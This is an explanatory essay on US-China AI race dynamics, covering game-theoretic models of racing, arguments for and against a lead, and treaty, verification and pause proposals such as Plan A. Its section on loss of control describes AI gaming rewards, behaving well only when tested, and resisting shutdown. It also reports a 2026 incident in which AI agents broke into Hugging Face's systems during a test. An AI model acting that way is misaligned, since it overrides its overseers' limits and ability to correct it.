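States could race towards superintelligence even if an intelligence explosion is impossible, through a security dilemma in which each side's reaction reinforces the other's mistaken belief. Suppose American leaders wrongly believe that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest, so they spend heavily on data centres and keep their results secret. Chinese leaders conclude that the Americans are close to something important and expand their own programme. American leaders then treat the Chinese expansion as proof that they were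 right to hurry.

In the late 1950s many American politicians and officials believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs later showed that it had only a handful. By then the United States had begun a large missile build-up, and the Soviet Union eventually responded with its own. A false belief about AI could be harder to correct, because satellite photographs can't rule out an intelligence explosion next year.

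A huge AI programme may look like a sensible precaution to leaders who see even a 5% chance that falling behind would end their country's independence. The case for it is much weaker if rushing could itself cause a disaster.

### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race in which teams can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

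The race depends mostly on skill when µ is high, but cutting corners on safety can easily decide the winner when µ is low. The teams' enmity, e, ranges from 0, when they don't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of the n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(en), capped at 1. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it would have won anyway. With two teams, each has an even chance of winning, so the added danger matters a lot. Each of five teams will probably lose whatever it does, so it has less reason to worry about the danger and cuts its safety further.

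The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information about capability raises the danger because a team that knows it is weak will cut its safety to have any hope of winning. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster. Teams that could not see how close the race was would be more careful.

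If skill and enmity both matter little, however, making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner will probably be skilled enough not to take risks. Less enmity always reduces the danger. In the example, halving it cuts the risk with two teams and public information from 42% to 23%.

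The teams in this model choose once and never see what the others decide, so it would be a mistake to conclude from it that governments should know as little as possible about each other's AI. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that keep advancing until each decides to stop, and they note that their model may also fit states. The further the leader goes, the higher the risk of a catastrophe that ends all profits for both. If another year of development would raise a company's profits by 8% and carry a 3% risk of catastrophe, it will want to continue. If the year would raise profits by 3% and carry an 8% risk, it will want to stop, provided its rival stops too.

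If each company can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop before the risk grows much larger than the profits justify. They may race until catastrophe is certain if each is slow to learn that the other has stopped, because neither can count on the other to follow its example in time. A company also won't stop if it thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops.

The two results concern different information. A state that learns a rival is close behind is more likely to cut corners, and it can stop more safely if it learns that the rival has stopped. Ideally, governments would reveal only that they have stopped, but an inspector who can confirm that a laboratory has stopped will probably also learn how advanced its work was.

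### A game between two states

A simple game shows how the risk of catastrophe changes a race. Suppose two states each get 3 if both hold back. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. But if anyone races, there is a probability d of a catastrophe that leaves both states with −10 instead. The expected payoffs to one of the states are:

| Outcome | d = 0 | d = 5% | d = 20% |
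|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Both race | 1 | 0.45 | −1.2 |

With no risk of catastrophe, this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. If d is the probability of catastrophe, racing against a rival that holds back is worth 4 − 14d, while holding back as well is worth 3. Once d exceeds 1/14, or about 7%, neither state wants to race if the other holds back.

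However, racing is still the best reply to a rival that races. The rival has already created the danger, so a state that holds back gets −10d and one that also races gets 1 − 11d, which is higher for any d below 1. There are now two stable outcomes: both states hold back, or both race, which is much worse. The states are no longer tempted to cheat, but each needs assurance about what the other will do.

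States need less assurance when the risk, d, is higher. By these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is above (1−d)/(13d). This threshold is 88% if d is 8%, 69% if d is 10%, and 31% if d is 20%. Fear of losing raises the threshold. If being left behind were worth −5 instead of 0, a state facing a 10% risk would need to be 93% sure that its rival would hold back.

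Fear of losing does not change the 7% threshold, which depends only on how a state values racing alone compared with mutual restraint. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, makes the same point with a slightly different game. There, a 10% risk of catastrophe is enough to remove the temptation to race if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% risk is enough if it is 99 times as bad. One reader replied that some leaders might value winning far more than this, for example because superintelligence could save them from dying of old age.

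The states also have to agree about the danger. If American leaders put d at 20% and Chinese leaders put it at 2%, China would still be tempted to race alone, and an American government that knew this would race as well.

The conclusion that a state should race if its rival does depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. Suppose the risk is 10% with one racer and 20% with two. A state facing a racer would then get −1 by holding back and −1.2 by racing, so it should hold back whatever its rival does. People who say that a state has no choice but to race are therefore assuming that its own racing adds little to the total risk.

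### RAND's dilemma and the Manhattan trap

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, set out the problem for RAND in more general terms. Two countries each choose steady or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c, whichever of them arrives first. If one country accelerates and the other does not, the steady one still has a chance x of arriving first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if:

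(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Otherwise mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual acceleration. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the left side is 24, so restraint is stable when the shared cost is above 24. A country could also lower the left side by promising its rival a larger share of the benefits. If this raised B to 60, restraint would be stable with a shared cost above 12.

They also consider a race that lasts for many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. If AGI is probably far off, a country that breaks an agreement can expect years of retaliation. If AGI could arrive next month, a country might win by briefly speeding up before anyone could respond. In the model, restraint is therefore easiest to sustain while AGI seems distant, which is also when leaders have least reason to think about restraint. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*,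 likewise finds that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race, such as misuse or the spread of dangerous AI, could create conditions for cooperation.

Abraham and colleagues leave the size of c open. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that c must be large if winning is as valuable as supporters of a race believe. These supporters assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If they are right, a rival would have good reason to attack before the project was finished. The race could avoid this danger only if the rival was unaware of the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought it could win. In the last case, the race would be too close for anyone to be sure of victory.

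The military advantage creates a second danger, because an AI that could defeat a superpower's army would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. Katzke and Futerman add that AI would give a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for rivals to keep up, which is also when control would be hardest to maintain. Even if the state kept control, whoever commanded the AI would have enormous power at home, so an American project meant to protect democracy might instead end democracy in the United States.

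In RAND's terms, A − B and c rise together. This is a strong argument against expecting the race to bring total victory at little risk. It is less conclusive about how likely a catastrophe is, because a very destructive technology can still be reliably controlled. It also doesn't apply to people who want to stay ahead in AI for ordinary commercial or military reasons.

The models assume that leaders decide rationally, which real people may not do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, better-paid but unsafe kind. Unsafe choices added to a risk to the person making them, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Attitudes to risk did not fully explain who chose unsafe development. The opponent's behaviour, habits formed in the first rounds and fear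 of falling behind also mattered. Volunteers are poor stand-ins for governments, and the risk fell only on the person who took it. But the result suggests that warning leaders about the danger may not be enough to prevent unsafe development if they see a rival pulling ahead.

### The case for racing

Supporters of racing argue that a lead can be used to make AI safer. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States give up part of it to do extra safety work during an intelligence explosion, and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. In GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, the former White House adviser on AI also argues that the United States should build a lead over China and use it to put safety first.

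If making a new system safe takes six extra months, a country needs a lead of more than six months to do the work and still finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* supports this in the version of its model with public information, where the leader becomes more careful as its lead grows. The argument appeals especially to anyone who thinks the rival will race regardless.

*Against racing to AGI* gives two more arguments for developing AGI quickly before rejecting racing. One is that safe AGI could cure diseases and make people much richer, and delay would postpone those benefits. The other is that researchers may be able to learn how to control very capable AI only by studying it, and may need its help. If so, slowing AI development would also slow safety research, making the extra time less useful.

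This last argument justifies building more capable systems but not racing to build them. Researchers could learn more from each new model if they had a year to study it before the next one. The argument for a lead also depends on the leader using it to slow down. The leader would have to know how far ahead it was, and to slow down just when it most feared being overtaken. If the leading American company slowed down alone, another American company might overtake it before China did.

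### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, published the most direct reply to Aschenbrenner. They argue that by racing, the United States might lose the race it provoked or cause a war. War could start because China attacked first, or because both sides handed more military decisions to machines and left themselves less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power might even automate its decision to launch, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

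The third danger is that people lose control of AI and neither country wins. In earlier arms races, the weapons had no aims of their own, so one side's loss was usually the other's gain. An AI that escaped control could harm both sides equally.

This fear rests on the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI do what people intend. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour that looks right, but they can't easily tell why a system behaves as it does. It may have learned to earn the reward in a way they didn't want, or to behave well only when it detects a test. A system pursuing almost any goal would also have some reason to gain resources and avoid being shut down, since both would help it succeed. If it were far more capable than people, they might be unable to correct it.

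Some of this has already happened on a small scale. Rendall and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The incident is evidence that AI can break rules to reach a goal, but not that it seeks power over people. Developers may also find better ways to train and monitor AI, and they can learn from the mistakes of weaker systems. In a 2023 review of the evidence, Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI was a large threat to human survival or that it was no threat.

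A race would make the problem worse, however large it was to begin with, because safety work takes time and people. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage says competition is already making AI companies cut corners. The least careful developer could also determine the outcome. If five projects each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance of at least one making that mistake would be 41%.

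Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. In the two-state game, accepting that risk would be rational if the rival was certain to race. With d at 20%, racing is worth −1.2 and holding back is worth −2.

Rendall and colleagues object to Aschenbrenner's plan in particular because it requires China to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then either to accept American terms or to be disarmed without intolerable harm. The plan also requires a US government that wants to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. An election could remove the second objection, but the first would remain under any president.

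### Whether the United States and China are racing

*Against racing to AGI* defines a country as racing if it makes decisions about advanced AI mainly to reach AGI before others. Spending a lot on AI does not by itself count as racing.

The US government's conduct is more consistent with a general wish to stay ahead in technology and sell American products than with a race to AGI. Its officials do talk as if there were a race, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win. But the government has also allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is odd if it believes that the first country to build AGI will dominate the other.

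China's published aims are broader still. In 2017 its State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on using AI in industry, science and public services. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously speak or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also see less secrecy on both sides than in the nuclear arms race.

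However, DeepSeek describes AGI as its goal, and in September 2025 the head of Alibaba, Eddie Wu, set out a path to superintelligence. If the Chinese government wanted to race, it would have good reasons to hide it, particularly while it depended on foreign chips. Public documents are therefore better evidence about China's priorities for the wider economy than about any secret project. They make it unlikely that China has organised its whole AI policy around AGI, but they don't rule out a smaller programme that could grow quickly.

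Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, says the story that China is racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance comes almost entirely from American actors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by one of his co-authors, describes how companies have used this story. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Alexandr Wang, a co-author of the MAIM proposal, was running the military contractor Scale AI when he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The company had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Soon after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

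These interests are a good reason to check the companies' claims about China, but they don't show that the claims are false. People without shares in AI companies have also warned about Chinese AI, and Transformer accepts that some of those who promote the story believe it. Transformer also discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has paid for work at some of the research institutes that influenced the Biden administration's China policy.

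The clearest race at present is between companies, most of them American. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Congress could enforce one between American companies, although no authority could enforce one between states. China's intentions would then affect only how much Congress dared to slow the companies down.

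## Agreements to slow, share or verify AI development

States that agreed to slow AI development would have to enforce the agreement themselves, and each would worry about being the only one to keep it. They would have to work out what to limit, how to detect a breach, how quickly to respond, and how much a state could gain by cheating before the others responded.

A shorter takeoff makes these agreements harder to maintain. If inspectors need two months to confirm a violation and other governments need another month to act, the violator has three months to improve its software. In that time, software that doubles in efficiency every year would become about 19% more efficient, while software that doubles every month would become eight times as efficient. At the faster rate, officials who wait for proof may act too late, but acting on weak evidence could wreck the agreement over a misunderstanding.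 The agreement's limits might also need revising every few weeks, and treaty bodies rarely work that fast.

### What inspectors can and cannot count

A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips draws more than 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city. Its buildings and cooling equipment are visible in satellite images, and chipmakers know who bought the chips. A cluster of 1,000 chips draws about as much as a large office building and is much easier to hide.

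*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses two ways to check where chips are. Inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately if governments let them in. Alternatively, chips could prove their location remotely, for example by responding to a timed signal. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip whose response arrives within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres from the sender.

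A chip's location doesn't show what the chip is being used for. The same data centre can serve customers, train a new model or run thousands of automated researchers, and inspectors would have to tell these uses apart without learning commercial or military secrets. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) outlines workable approaches for some agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons.

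Algorithms are even harder to control, because a better training method may fit on a few pages or in one person's memory. If better algorithms kept cutting the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of three each year, then after three years a developer could obey a fixed cap on training computation and still produce a model that would have needed 27 times the cap at the start. To hold capability steady, governments would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year, and eventually the clusters they had to detect would be too small to find.

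In *International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager examine which forms of governance are likely to last. They argue that voluntary rules fail when the gain from breaking them outweighs the harm from disapproval, and that national standards weaken when countries compete by loosening them. For powerful military technologies, they find a strong historical precedent for only one multilateral arrangement, which combines non-proliferation with norms about use, as for nuclear weapons.

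Nuclear non-proliferation is a useful comparison for AI agreements because chips are the closest equivalent to enriched uranium. But non-proliferation survived several failures, including North Korea's bomb, because one more nuclear state could not overpower the rest. In a fast takeoff, a single party that cheated successfully might be able to overpower all the others.

### Limits on training and on automated research

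The simplest proposals would limit how much computing power a developer may use to train a model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted such a treaty, borrowing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs, track chips and check how their owners use them. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, but people could still use today's AI. Without the research ban, better algorithms could let developers build more capable AI without exceeding the training limit. But to enforce the ban, governments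 would have to monitor researchers as well as chips, and many useful experiments are small and therefore hard to detect.

A narrower approach would limit only the use of AI to develop new AI. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found the word vague and suggested a definition. Under its proposal, experts would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research or to new uses of existing AI. AI might still progress much faster under this proposal than it does today.

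This is easier to accept than a ban because the parties give up little if the danger never appears. Its main weakness is the thresholds, which would depend on measurements as imprecise as those METR made at Anthropic.

### A convention at the threshold

In *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (2026), a note published by Forethought, MacAskill proposes postponing most of the bargaining between countries until an intelligence explosion is about to begin. A panel of experts would decide when AI had crossed a threshold, guided by technical tests, investment figures and economic indicators. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month once the panel made that decision. Other countries that verifiably paused too could send delegates to a convention, which would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space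 and the protection of democracy.

By then the danger should be obvious to more politicians, and AI could help the delegates think. No country would yet be so far ahead that it could ignore other countries' threats to steal its models or withhold equipment. MacAskill still expects the United States to make most of the decisions, as it did in writing the United Nations Charter.

A month is very short, though. Delegates in San Francisco needed two months to finish the UN Charter in 1945, even with a draft the great powers had prepared the year before. MacAskill expects a planned convention to encourage similar preparation, which may be its main benefit. He also accepts that the plan helps only if the takeoff lasts months or a few years and the leader is more than a month ahead. In a takeoff lasting weeks, the explosion could be well under way before the delegates met, unless the pause began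 automatically. The convention's treaties might also soon lose their force if the United States became too powerful for anyone to hold it to them.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "Plan A" because it is a recommendation rather than a forecast.

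Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains the steps. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records, and then move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies keep training models below a capability ceiling, which the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s the countries pause development at about the level of the most brilliant people and use the resulting systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

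The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. A comment in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* puts such a project's computing power at about a thirtieth of what leading companies had before the deal. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year and the secret project could use them, the improvements would make up for this shortfall in about three years. The estimate of more than a decade therefore depends on slowing software progress, or at least on keeping the best methods away from secret projects.

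The larger danger may come from the chips the deal allows. Plan A holds back software progress but lets computing power keep growing, so an intelligence explosion would be much faster if the deal collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates how much faster, using the AI Futures Project's assumption that ten times as much computing power makes an explosion about five times as fast.

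| If the deal fails in | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | A one-year explosion would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | The same | The same | One year |
| 2033 | About 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | About 600 times | Less than a day |

Plan A proposes a stricter version of deterrence by sabotage. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada for the same reason. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running.

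Forethought doubts that either side could detect a breach and destroy the data centres in time, and doubts even more that it would choose to. The threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would do so much harm to the country that made it. If the United States cheated and China responded as planned, both would lose most of their computing power and perhaps most of their automated industry. China would also fall further behind, from about half of America's computing power to about a tenth, because the United States would have more chips in storage.

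Forethought leans towards stopping the growth in chips and letting software advance slowly. If that turned out badly, governments could add chips later, whereas few would agree to destroy factories and data centres that had become enormously valuable. However, software is easier to steal than chips, and large models that reason in readable text may be safer than smaller ones that don't.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to learn on the job, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents shout at each other until they reach a compromise. A state would be reluctant to let a rival threaten its economy without knowing how the two would settle such disputes. One of the scenario's creators replied that even this would be better than the present situation, and invited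 critics to suggest a better institution. The reply is a fair defence of the goal, but disputes over new methods would be frequent, and each could end in the destruction of data centres.

The article also warns that inspections could enable surveillance, because inspectors would need physical access to the data passing through most data centres. If people used AI in nearly all their activities, governments could read the data from them.

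### A joint project and the Baruch Plan

States could run a joint AI project instead of inspecting one another's. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a "Multinational AGI Consortium" and a global cap on the computing power used for training.

The United States tried something similar with atomic energy. In June 1946 its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to a United Nations commission that an international authority own or manage every dangerous part of the industry, beginning with uranium mines. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. It also opposed intrusive inspections, and refused to give up its veto over punishments because it expected the Western majority to outvote it. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining,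 but the plan never took effect.

Historians disagree about whether better terms could have saved the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy. Stalin was already building a bomb and may never have intended to stop, while the United States tested two of its own in the Pacific during the negotiations. Either way, the United States wanted to keep its advantage until it could trust the controls, and the Soviet Union would not accept controls while the United States kept that advantage. The United States and China would face the same problem with AI, and a fast takeoff would leave them less time to trade small concessions.

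MacAskill's proposal in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) draws on a more successful precedent, Intelsat, which was founded in 1964 and ran communications satellites for a group of countries. The United States at first held most of the votes, and an AGI project on the same model would be easier for Washington to accept. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own organisation, and China might do the same.

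Control of a joint AGI project would also matter far more than control of a satellite network. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* points out that the first project to build superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, even if many countries jointly owned the project. Whoever controlled its governing board might then control the world, so states would probably fight harder over votes than the Soviet Union did over its veto.

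### Sharing the benefits

The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. Plan A similarly offers other countries data centres on their territory, access to the best AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

A promise of future wealth suffers from the commitment problem. Data centres abroad are a better guarantee, since the host country can seize them. Sharing also has to cover growth, not just income. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy growing by 150% a year and a Chinese one growing by 100%. If they started at equal size, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years, and China would have good reason to leave the agreement long before then. Plan A therefore confines AI-driven industry to zones that every party can monitor.

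### Where things stood in December 2026

As of December 2026, no agreement in force limited how capable AI could become. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the United States and China announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American text uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". President Trump uses "Super Intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the talks are not specifically about superintelligence in the usual sense.

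In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China also expected to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of them, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* adds that a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen that month was meant to advance the dialogue.

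An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for example, an escaped American AI attacked Chinese computers. It would do little to stop a government from racing in secret, and it works only if both sides answer. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but rarely used it.

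Agreements among companies are also voluntary. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Jakarta Post reports that Microsoft and Amazon declined to sign. It also reports that Washington has dismissed global oversight as a "globalist scheme" and that the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization has no binding force.

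Earlier that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk endorsed the essay, but Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Evaluators could make a later agreement easier to verify, but they don't oblige a company to slow down.

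Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest proposal in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which The Long Game dates to 23 September. According to Common Dreams, it would ban the development and use of superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee AI. Sanders has urged "the new Democratic majority" to act, but unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, and Trump would probably veto this one.

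### Whether restraint hands the lead to others

The usual objection to such a law is that China would build superintelligence instead. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* estimates the American lead at about eight months. If that is right, stopping alone for a year would leave the United States four months behind, assuming China continued at the same pace. The United States would also have less to offer in negotiations because it would already have stopped.

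Supporters of a pause reply that it should be international. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, wants the United States to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate a deal with China. A promise to stop if China also stops would answer the objection better, because it gives China a reason to agree. If each side prefers mutual restraint but fears being left behind, inspections can reassure each that the other is complying.

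Even a mutual pause could change which country leads. Under Plan A, China would gain access to American algorithms and nearly catch up in computing power. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Washington is therefore most likely to refuse the terms most attractive to Beijing, while a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to China like containment. Forethought shares the worry about China, but judges that Plan A would reduce the risk of losing control of AI by more than it increased the risk of Chinese domination. That comparison would probably not persuade an American president who thought AI was easy to control.

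IFP wants the United States to extend its lead through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, while using the dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare for verification. A longer lead would make it safer for the United States to pause and might give China more reason to want a deal. But it could also convince Chinese leaders that talk of safety is a way to keep their country behind.

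A badly designed pause could be worse than none. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that it might use up political support and the leader's advantage while chips accumulated for a faster takeoff later. This is a good reason to develop verification before governments need it. IFP recommends building a data centre that outsiders can fully verify, which would be useful even without a treaty. Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring technology for Plan A to take one or two years to develop. If the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, even a programme that began now might finish too late.
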